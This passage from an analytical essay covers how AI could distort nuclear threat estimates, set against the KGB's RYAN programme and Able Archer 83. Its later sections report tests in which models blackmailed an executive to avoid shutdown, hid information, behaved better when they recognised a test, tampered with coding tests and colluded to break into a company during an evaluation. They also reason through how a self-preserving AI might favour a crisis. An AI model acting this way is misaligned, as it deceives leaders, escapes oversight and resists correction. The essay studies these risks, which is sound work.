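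By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage in the review describes a claim that a pre-emptive attack would follow within weeks. But the board found no evidence that the model was connected to any war plan, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo. The board suspected that the score impressed Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

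The score may have been roughly right, since the Soviet Union really was falling behind. The mistake was to treat Soviet weakness as a sign of imminent attack. KGB analysts assumed that an America with a decisive lead might strike, and the model, as the board describes it, did not test that assumption. A leader who saw the score fall from month to month was seeing economic and military decline that his intelligence service presented as a growing risk of attack.

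The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of attack. In February 1983 headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The list of signs grew to include blood drives, sales of gold and fine paintings, and unusual activity at banks and slaughterhouses. A reply of "nothing found" would have been useful, because the absence of preparations is evidence against an attack, but headquarters wanted reports of possible preparations. In March 1984 it praised the London station for a story about a local campaign for blood donors.

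None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was near, but they sent alarming material because headquarters in Moscow kept asking for it. In one case, the station used information from a British newspaper to report a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Such reports reached Moscow with little context and no clear source. They seemed to confirm what headquarters feared, so it asked for more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", and the officers who could have broken it mostly kept their doubts to themselves.

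American estimates were distorted in the opposite direction. Analysts decided early that Soviet talk of war was propaganda, and two formal estimates in 1984 stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence was far too thin for such confidence and accused the analysts of explaining away facts that didn't fit. President Reagan had asked one of his diplomats whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only pretending to. The National Security Archive, after reviewing the documents, concludes that they were doing both.

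### How dangerous was Able Archer?

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version included new procedures and a simulated move from normal readiness to full alert, and much of it looked like preparation for war. In 1984 the KGB compiled a catalogue of warning signs, several of which a realistic exercise also produces. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, they included busy command centres, urgent messages between allies and higher combat readiness.

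Soviet forces reacted far more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended nearly all other flights for a week. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were kept at 30-minute readiness around the clock. American officers in Europe saw part of this and chose not to raise their own alert. The board thought the officers had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

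Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it admitted that the depth of the worry was hard to judge. It also thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The most detailed case against a near miss is *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, who used archives across the former Soviet bloc. He concludes that RYAN in 1983 was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" and that Soviet leaders never took the exercise for a real attack. He quotes Andropov telling the head of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

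Andropov said this two months after telling the KGB that a first strike was possible. He may have changed his mind or exaggerated to one audience. Able Archer does not appear in the Politburo records that historians have seen, but some records remain closed, and Andropov spent that autumn in hospital.

Later testimony doesn't settle the matter. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, said in 2015 that the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a strike. The historian Gordon Barrass has argued that what people said at the time deserves more weight than what they said later. In reply, Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites British records showing that senior intelligence officials in London had reviewed the danger by March 1984. But some of Britain's information came from Gordievsky, as did much of the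 information in the American review. The American general who had chosen not to respond to the Soviet alert became alarmed about it years later. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that he did so after learning of Gordievsky's report, with no new evidence of what Soviet forces had done. Several of the apparent confirmations may therefore come from Gordievsky.

The evidence for fear among Soviet military commanders is stronger. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 show that they thought the country was vulnerable to a Western first strike. An American intelligence record released in 2021 indicates that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Local commanders probably took risky precautions, but the claim that Moscow nearly launched a war remains unproven.

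RYAN is still a good example of slow distortion even if Miles is right about Able Archer. Most of the board's best examples of the reporting cycle date from 1984, after the exercise, so they could not have caused the alert, but they show how an intelligence service can make itself more afraid while the other side does very little.

### AI in the estimate cycle

The KGB's cycle depended on people who collected, selected, summarised and interpreted reports, then decided what to look for next. AI can now help with each of these steps. A misaligned AI or a foreign power could exploit that, but an ordinary flaw in the AI would be enough to make threat estimates start to drift.

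Software that chooses which reports an analyst sees first has to learn what is relevant, and the easiest evidence to get is what analysts have cited before. If past estimates cited launcher movements more often than diplomatic visits, the software will show more reports of launcher movements. Analysts will cite those reports, and the next version of the software will learn from their citations, so threat estimates can become distorted even if every report is true.

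Language models can drop caveats when they summarise. In 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten language models, with the originals. The summaries often made broader claims than the originals, and they were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to be accurate made this worse. A summary of an intelligence report that a single source of unknown reliability "may have seen" warheads could lose those qualifications in the same way. Reassuring reports could lose theirs too, so whether threat estimates drift up or down would depend on which kind of report the agency receives more often. An agency that has asked its officers for warning signs will mostly receive warnings, so its estimates would tend to drift up.

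The clearest experimental evidence concerns drafting. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that was set to favour one side and suggested how to continue their sentences. People who used it wrote more sentences supporting its side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved the same way. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted.

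Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. The assistant's suggestions shifted opinions more than reading similar arguments did. Warning some participants, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift.

These participants were members of the public writing one short text. An analyst who has followed the same missile brigade for ten years has firmer views, and reviewers check his work. But he also writes estimates every week for years, and his reviewers may use the same assistant. No published experiment has followed people for that long, so nobody knows whether the shifts would add up, level off or fade as analysts got used to the tool.

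An AI that proposes what to collect next could repeat the KGB's mistake in a less noticeable way. If it detects more activity at a garrison and recommends photographing it twice as often, analysts will see about twice as many launchers leaving, even if the brigade hasn't changed its routine. Anyone who looks only at the number of sightings will conclude that activity has doubled. A careful analyst would divide the sightings by the number of photographs, if they knew that number had changed.

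AI systems can also reuse past AI summaries as evidence. If one quarter's summary mentions "heightened activity" at a base, the next quarter's system may retrieve both that summary and the reports behind it, so one observation counts twice. After several quarters, an estimate could cite a long record of concern that consists largely of earlier AI summaries, which may no longer be labeled as machine-written.

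Glickman and Sharot tested a loop of this kind in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI trained on these judgements answered "sad" about 65% of the time, because it learned the bias as if it were a rule. New participants who worked with this AI then became more likely to answer "sad" themselves, even on judgements they made before seeing its answer. The bias grew much less when people worked with other people. The same research found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the loop amplifies whatever the system has learned, whether accurate or biased.

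In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models gradually lose information about rare cases and produce more and more of what is typical. Threat estimates from such models could be too low, because surprise attacks are rare. Later research found that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the original human data and add the new text to it.

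Finally, several agencies may use the same model. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force, and a president could ask why. Agencies that draft with the same model would be more likely to agree, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if their mistakes had been unrelated. The larger and more accurate models tended to make the most similar errors.

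### Synthetic foresight

The AI described so far only handles reports of past events. Generative models can also write detailed accounts of what an adversary might do next, as the CIA's simulated foreign leaders do. In one theory, these accounts are called "synthetic foresight" and could distort nuclear planning over time through three mechanisms.

One distortion is that unlikely escalation comes to seem normal. A planning staff can write only a few nuclear war scenarios a year, while a model can produce thousands. If many of them end with a Chinese nuclear strike after an American naval patrol, planners may begin to treat that as an ordinary possibility and write it into doctrine. How often a model generates an outcome is no evidence of how likely it is, but people tend to judge outcomes they can easily picture as more probable.

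A model may also turn an ambiguous act into a confident statement of intent. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it arranged the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts understood this as restraint. A system that classifies events by type might record only a missile attack on an American base. If it labels the attack "hostile, high confidence", an analyst who suspects restraint has to argue against that rating.

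The remaining mechanism is feedback between the two sides. In one invented crisis used to illustrate the theory, an American system reports an 82% chance that China will strike Guam or Okinawa within four days, and American forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack and recommends readying missiles. The American system counts the readied missiles as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%. This is the same feedback as in Schelling's example of the radar crews, except that each side's first alarm comes from a simulation.

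The support for synthetic foresight consists of argument and fictional scenarios, partly written with chatbots. No one has measured whether planners who read machine-written scenarios raise their estimates of the likelihood of war, or by how much. Some indirect evidence supports the theory: the models in Payne's war games escalated readily, though the rules rewarded them for it, and the KGB's reporting cycle resembles one side of the feedback mechanism. But American and Soviet staffs rehearsed nuclear war for decades without coming to see it as normal enough to start one, and in 1983 American officers declined to escalate as the spiral would require. The theory identifies plausible risks, and the first would be easy to test by giving planners different numbers of scenarios and asking for their estimates.

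### Eight per cent a quarter

A small bias repeated in every revision could raise a threat estimate about fourfold in five years. Suppose that a government puts the chance that a crisis with its neighbour would lead to an attack at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It revises the estimate every quarter, and each revision multiplies the odds by 1.08 without good reason. The first revision raises the odds to 1.08 to 19, or 5.4%, and few reviewers would object to that change. After 20 revisions, the odds have grown by a factor of about 4.7 (1.08^20), and the estimate is close to 20%.

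The table shows how this distortion affects a leader's decision in a crisis. As in the earlier example, each alarming report doubles the leader's estimated odds of an attack, and the leader would strike first if the estimated probability rose above 60%.

| Years of drift | Estimate before the crisis | Alarming reports needed to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 4 |
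| 3 | 11.7% | 4 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 4 |
| 5 | 19.7% | 3 |

Each quarter's slant shifts the threat estimate about a ninth as much as one alarming report would. Over five years, the slants have the combined effect of a little more than two such reports, but there are no actual reports for anyone to check.

Drift also weakens the protection a leader gets from reading every report. Suppose no attack is coming and ten reports arrive, each with a one-in-three chance of being alarming. A leader who initially puts the chance of attack at 5% and reads all ten would strike only if at least eight were alarming, which happens in about one in 300 such crises. After five years of drift, seven would be enough, which happens in about one in 50. The reports are still honest and his threshold for striking is unchanged, but he is almost six times as likely to strike when no attack is coming.

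The errors matter because they all point the same way. If each revision were as likely to divide the odds by 1.08 as to multiply them by it, the estimate would end up between 3.7% and 6.7% about three times out of four. An imprecise but unbiased system is therefore much less dangerous than a precise one with a slight bias.

The 8% figure is invented for illustration, and no one has measured such a drift in a real agency. Reviewers who removed half of each slant would limit the estimate to about 10% after five years, and the leader would then need four reports. The calculation also assumes that the leader adopts his government's estimate as his own, which Eisenhower didn't do.

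### Why drift is hard to see

Analysts usually compare a new estimate with the last one, and the change from one quarter to the next is tiny. After five years, many of the people who wrote the first estimate will have moved to other jobs. The change is even harder to see in words than in numbers. Since 2015 a directive has told American intelligence analysts to use "very unlikely" for any probability between 5% and 20%, so all the drift in the table could occur without any change in wording. A leader who reads only those words might not become more alarmed. The drift would still reach him if a system showed him the underlying number, or if his staff had used it to set alert levels and write war plans.

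Officials also have no right answer to check the estimates against. A weather forecaster who says 20% when the true chance of rain is 5% will find out within a few months by counting the days it rained. Nuclear crises are rare, and so far none has ended in a nuclear attack. If the true chance of an attack were 20% in each crisis, there would still be about a one in nine chance that ten in a row ended without one. It would take 14 such crises for that chance to fall below 5%, and by then the government would have replaced the software many times.

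Slow distortion is hard to detect because a rising estimate may be correct. An analyst who sees the estimate climb while the other side builds missiles has good reason to believe it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was modernising its forces, which made Team B's exaggerations harder to spot. Secrecy makes detection harder still, because the academics, journalists and foreign experts who might notice a bias can't see the estimate or the reports behind it.

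### What could correct it

Rival agencies can expose a drift in threat estimates if they work from different evidence and want different things. Their disagreement over the missile gap showed readers of the estimate that the highest figure was uncertain, though it did not produce the right number. The State Department and the CIA have disagreed often enough for presidents to expect it. Much of this benefit would be lost if the agencies used the same AI model. A shared fear has the same effect. When Moscow recruited the Czechoslovak and East German services to RYAN, headquarters rewarded them for finding the same signs, and the KGB official in charge called Czechoslovak reporting on an American emergency agency "priceless".

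Surprises can correct an estimate more forcefully. Satellite photographs corrected the estimate of a missile gap within months of becoming available. The fear behind RYAN faded when an attack that the KGB had expected for more than two years failed to come, and when the huge search for preparations had found nothing concrete, as far as the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could tell. By early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, and a senior officer in Moscow replied with an obscenity when a visiting colleague from the London station raised RYAN.

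But the lack of an attack was probably not enough to lower the threat estimate by itself. The Soviet Union had dismissed the chief of its General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, in 1984, and its defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died that December. Both had warned loudly of an American first strike. An organisation with staff, budgets and reporting deadlines devoted to a threat will keep looking for it. In 1989 RYAN still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities, four years after KGB officers had stopped believing in it.

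Surprises can also push an estimate too far the other way, as happened in the 1960s, when forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low after the missile gap turned out to be false. They can also come too late. A government whose estimate has drifted from 5% to 20% might learn of its mistake from a defector, a new satellite or a change of leadership in the rival country, but only a year after the crisis in which the estimate mattered.

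## Whether error, an outside power or the AI's own aims would do the steering

A government that discovered such a drift would still have to find out whether the AI had made mistakes, someone had tampered with it, or it had been pursuing an aim of its own. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. An error has already led the American military to prepare a dangerous operation. Researchers have altered models in experiments, but nobody has publicly shown tampering with a system used in nuclear decisions. The case that an AI might pursue its own aims rests on argument and staged tests.

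### The Chinese ship

During the war between the United States and Iran in spring 2026, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military planned to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN that September that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce it (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

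Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays the account of CNN's sources. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

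This account depends on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out, and the Pentagon had not commented officially when the story came out. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests that China might only have protested. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but neither side used force.

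The Yinhe incident also shows that American intelligence could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first, because readers had no reason to treat a report in the usual format differently from any other.

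Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has published what contrary evidence the analyst had. If the manifest was ambiguous and he had nothing else to check it against, he used a source carelessly but did not overlook a warning.

An error in a busier operation had worse results. On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command software, and it is still disputed how much Maven contributed to the mistake. An official had time to look twice at one ship, but it is much harder to do that for each of 1,000 targets in a day.

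### Overload and blind spots

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that ordinary human mistakes, amplified by machines, could be enough for a catastrophe, even if the AI launched nothing, recommended no strike and was not hostile. They think current systems could do this by flooding leaders with information in a crisis, worsening the blind spots in human judgement and speeding up escalation.

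Overload can mislead a leader even if nobody withholds anything. Suppose the leader has time to read only three of the ten true reports in the earlier example, five of which were alarming and five reassuring. Software that ranks reports by urgency will put launcher movements above a foreign minister's travel plans, so he reads three alarming ones, and his estimate rises from 5% to 30%. No one has manipulated him, and an investigator who checked whether he had received all ten reports would find nothing wrong.

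The prominence effect is one of the blind spots that Slovic and Lin have described. People choosing between options tend to give most weight to whatever is easiest to defend, even if they would say beforehand that they care just as much about other things. In war, the easiest thing to defend is usually national security. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, a summary of their 2020 paper, suggests that the effect probably influenced the Truman administration's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A decision-support system could strengthen the effect by giving precise figures for the aircraft each option would save but only a vague figure for the civilians it would kill.

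Surveys provide good evidence that people have such biases, but no experiment has measured whether AI worsens them in a nuclear decision. The ship incident supports the simpler claim that people act on a machine's mistakes. Slovic goes further in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, which warns that AI deceptions and self-deception together may make nuclear war inevitable unless states abolish the weapons. But any fixed yearly risk makes war almost certain over enough centuries. AI matters to the extent that it changes the yearly risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that change.

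### Planted content

An outside power can influence a model without breaking into any computer system, by publishing material the model will learn from or look up. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, 33% of the time. Later that year a study in Harvard's Misinformation Review tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites. Part of the difference comes from NewsGuard's questions, some of which took the false claim for granted.

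The Harvard study traced the bad answers mainly to subjects on which reliable sources had published little. This is less reassuring in a crisis than in ordinary use, because in the first hours after an explosion at a border post there may be almost no reliable reporting, and whoever publishes first can fill the gap. Secret intelligence only partly protects an agency's own system. If the system also draws on public sources, as the chatbot in the ship case did, it can mix planted material with genuine intercepts.

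Tampering during training is harder to undo. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared and then behaved badly. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small number of planted documents could create such a behaviour, and that the number hardly grew with the size of the model. In that experiment the cue only made the models write gibberish, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones. It is unclear whether anyone could plant something as subtle as a tendency to overrate Pakistani threats.

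### Suppliers and insiders

The people who build or run a model have the easiest access to it. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the result was absurd. An insider who told a model to treat one country's denials with slightly more suspicion would probably go unnoticed for much longer.

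A model can also favour the state where it was made. The US government's centre for testing AI reported in September 2025 that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. The centre was comparing a foreign competitor with American products, so its choice of narratives could have affected the result. But few governments build their own leading models, and the rest will have to accept the leanings of the models they use. Separate government tools may not help much. Hindustan Times quotes a former senior American official as telling CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

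A compromised supplier has a Cold War precedent. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over the years, including India and Pakistan. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages, and used this access to listen. Steering a customer's decisions with false information would carry a much greater risk of discovery, because the customer might act on the information and learn that it was false.

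It is also unclear who would want to push a nuclear power towards a strike. A rival who could tamper with an American system would normally want the president to feel safe, or to believe that a war would go badly for him. Convincing him that an attack was coming would invite a pre-emptive strike on the rival's own cities. Those with a reason to raise a false alarm are usually third parties. Cold War strategists called a war that a third party provokes between two others a "catalytic war", and the hoax call to President Zardari may have been a crude attempt to start one. An ally that wants its protector to intervene has a similar but weaker motive.

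A government official who favours a strike has both a motive to steer the AI and the access to do it, and so does the leader. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, warns that bad leaders could set their AI systems to put military advantage above everything else. A leader who did that in peacetime might get his own preference back in a crisis as if it were independent advice.

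There is no publicly known case of a state tampering with an AI that another state uses for nuclear analysis. This is weak reassurance, because a successful operation would stay secret, as the CIA's ownership of the encryption company Crypto AG did for decades.

### The argument for a misaligned adviser

An AI has an aim, in the sense used here, if its behaviour keeps pushing towards some outcome, whether or not it is conscious. A model would have both the reason and the ability to manipulate a leader if its aim conflicted with that of its operators, influence over leaders would serve that aim, it could persuade them, and nobody would catch it in time.

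Developers train models by rewarding behaviour, and a model may learn an aim that earns the reward in training but differs from what they wanted. Models given coding tasks have often passed the tests by tampering with them, so narrow unintended aims are well documented. It is much less clear whether a model could hold a broad aim and keep it across months and thousands of separate conversations. The aim could also come from an instruction. The article in Infobae suggests that a military AI told simply to "win" could become uncontrollable in unpredictable ways.

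Influence over governments would help an AI achieve many different aims, because governments decide who gets chips and electricity, which AI systems stay switched on, and what rules apply to those systems. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final aims tend to pursue the same means. But it applies only to an AI whose aim extends beyond its current task. Influence over next year's energy policy would not help a model that aims only to get a high rating for its current answer.

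Persuasion is the best supported step, given how AI did against professional persuaders, though nobody has tested it on a head of state.

Whether the steering would stay hidden is harder to judge. If the chance that a reader notices the slant in any one summary is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one reader notices something over 20,000 summaries is about 86%. But the reader would probably report it as a mistake, because AI systems make so many innocent ones. Anthropic tested detection in 2025 by training a hidden aim into a model and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and a government that rents access to a commercial model is in much the same position.

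Thorne objects that the usual story of a rogue AI requires today's systems to become generally intelligent, develop independent goals and gain control over the physical world, all of which are large, unproven steps. The objection is weaker against a misaligned adviser, because the president already controls the weapons and a model can be persuasive without being generally intelligent. But the argument about such an adviser still depends on four steps. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have a chance of about 6%. They are probably not independent, since a model that could keep an aim for months would presumably also be better at persuading people and hiding. This raises the figure, but how much is a matter of judgement.

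### What tests of deception show

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario a model managed email for a fictional firm, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. This was plainly manipulation, because the models exploited the weakness of a man with power over them. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

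A test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies AI deception, is closer to an adviser's work. In September 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in 13% of tests. After training designed to prevent this, the rate fell to 0.4%.

Part of this improvement may come from the models recognising tests. The researchers found that models took more covert actions when they were less aware of being tested. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was a test. Results like these could mislead in either direction, because artificial scenarios can provoke behaviour that would never come up in an office, and a model that recognises the test can look safer than it is.

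Even at a rate of 0.4%, an agency that asked 5,000 questions a day would get 20 covert omissions daily, if the rate carried over to ordinary work. As with drift, the omissions would distort a threat estimate mainly if they favoured the same conclusion, which these tests did not measure.

The evidence from 2026 concerns disobedience more than deception. Late that September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An adviser that exceeded its scope might query databases without permission or send a draft to someone who should not have it. The reported reason does not show that the model lied or had a lasting aim.

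That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that bad conduct in a test can have real effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored. The incident is the best evidence yet that many copies of a model can cooperate without permission, but it is poor evidence that an AI would have political ambitions, since the agents were pursuing their assigned task by means nobody had allowed.

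### Why an AI would risk a war

The most obvious objection to the idea that a misaligned AI adviser would push leaders towards nuclear war is that the war would be terrible for the AI too. Models run in data centres that need constant power and replacement parts, and most of the advanced chips are made in Taiwan. A war between the United States and China would probably destroy much of this infrastructure. An AI that wanted to survive would have more reason than most advisers to prevent such a war.

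This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would aim at war, but it might still risk one. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 10% chance of being shut down in the next year if the world stays calm. In a crisis, officials would depend on it and be more reluctant to switch it off, so that chance would fall to 4%, but there would also be a 1% chance of a war that destroyed it. Its total chance of being shut down or destroyed would be about 5%, so it would prefer the crisis even though it has nothing to gain from war. Human leaders have reasoned this way. Khrushchev did not want a nuclear war in 1962, but he risked one by sending missiles to Cuba.

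An AI with smaller aims would need to take only smaller risks. A model about to be replaced could point out that changing systems in the middle of a border dispute is dangerous. A loyal adviser might make the same reasonable argument, so officials would have trouble recognising it as self-serving. A model whose makers faced joint American and Chinese limits could gain if each government came to suspect the other of cheating. It could encourage that suspicion without mentioning nuclear weapons, but a president who had absorbed it for years would enter the next crisis with a higher estimate of the danger.

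An AI that aimed for one country's victory, because of its instructions or because someone had tampered with it, might favour a first strike that it expected to succeed. That expectation would depend on its own forecast of the enemy's retaliation. The models in Payne's wargame misjudged each other's restraint at the decisive moment, so there is little reason to trust such a forecast.

The prospect of losing its data centres would not deter an AI with short-sighted aims. A model that pursued only a high score on today's task would disregard what happened to the power grid tomorrow. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem closer to this than to an AI with a hidden long-term plan. A model of this kind could push a leader towards a strike simply because confident recommendations had earned good ratings in training.

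### RAND's conditions for extinction

For a 2025 study, RAND researchers examined whether AI could kill every human being. One of them, Michael Vermeer, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that three of them began with the hypothesis that it could not, then considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

They concluded that nuclear war would not cause human extinction, even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all farmland. They could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases or from the secret production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. In any of these scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control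 the physical systems that cause it, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

Critics reply that extinction is the wrong test. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be among the worst events in history even if the survivors rebuilt, and Vermeer himself calls the nuclear case "cataclysmic". Most of RAND's conditions also do not apply to a nuclear adviser. The AI could cause a war by accepting a risk or making a mistake, without having extinction as its objective. It does not need control of the weapons, because the leader has it, or to outlast society, because the damage would already have happened. It would still need to persuade the leader, but in a short crisis it would have to hide its purpose for days at most.

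Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war, however, could start by accident. RAND's result is therefore reassuring about human survival but is little help in judging the risk of bad advice.

### Leaders who will not hand over the decision

Some sceptics accept the danger of nuclear war but think people worry about the wrong cause. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of his life, or blindly follow its advice against his own judgement. It says politicians are too confident in themselves to let an AI choose even a Supreme Court justice. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces to suppliers found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI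 even "almost all of the time".

These are strong reasons to expect humans to keep the formal decision, although they also have some incentives to give it up. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an adversary may doubt that a president would retaliate but could not expect a machine to back down out of fear. In earlier survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, whose participants included British members of parliament, threats backed by an automated launch system seemed more credible. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* suggests that a leader might also let an AI decide in order to escape the judgement of history. That is speculation, and a leader who built such a system would surely be blamed for it.

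An AI can manipulate a leader without being given any authority. A leader knows he is deferring when he follows advice against his own judgement, but if the advice has changed his judgement, he believes he is deciding for himself, as most of Anthropic's analysts did about their recommendations. Self-confidence may keep him from giving a machine authority, but it could also make him slower to suspect that his own view came from one. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, questions promises to keep a human "in the loop" for the same reason.

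AI Frontiers' larger claim, that humans remain the likelier cause of a nuclear war, is harder to dispute. It argues that AI will add to the danger by fuelling an arms race, encouraging misjudgement and enabling weapons that leave less time to decide. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but leaders who believe that the winner in AI takes everything may not tolerate being that far behind in AI. Fear of falling behind could lead a government to start a war even if no AI system misled anyone. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, similarly complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real near miss.

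The two explanations overlap because a human gives the order in every scenario discussed here. If a president had sent troops to a Chinese ship and a war had followed, historians could fairly have blamed him, the analyst or the chatbot. On present evidence, an AI is most likely to mislead a leader by mistake, and interference by an insider is more plausible than a model pursuing its own plan. This ranking could change because developers keep making models more capable and giving them longer tasks, while tests of deception become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

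### Telling the causes apart

A single false report cannot show whether the AI made a mistake, someone had tampered with it, or it was pursuing its own aim, because any of these could produce the same report. Investigators would learn more from many reports. If errors were equally likely to exaggerate a threat or play it down, at least 15 of 20 false reports would exaggerate it only about 2% of the time. A count like that would show that the system leaned one way but not why, because a model that learned from an agency eager for warnings would lean the same way without anyone steering it.

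Records of who changed the model, and when, could reveal an insider who had tampered with it. Exposing a model's own aim would be harder. The clearest sign would be slanted advice that stopped when the model seemed to recognise a test, but an outsider could produce the same pattern by making the model respond to a hidden cue.

All of this takes months and access that only the developer may have. A leader in a crisis has neither the time nor the access, and the public knows even less. Accounts of the Chinese ship incident published half a year later left unclear whether the analyst's chatbot was a commercial product or one of the government's own.

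## Safeguards, and the case that AI advice could restrain leaders

Leaders can take precautions against bad AI advice even when they can't find out in time why it is wrong. Most safeguards work equally well whether the cause is an error, tampering or a misaligned model, so it is more useful to judge each one by the form of influence it stops. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on the people who advise leaders, and much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and studies of past presidents.

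### One-sided briefing

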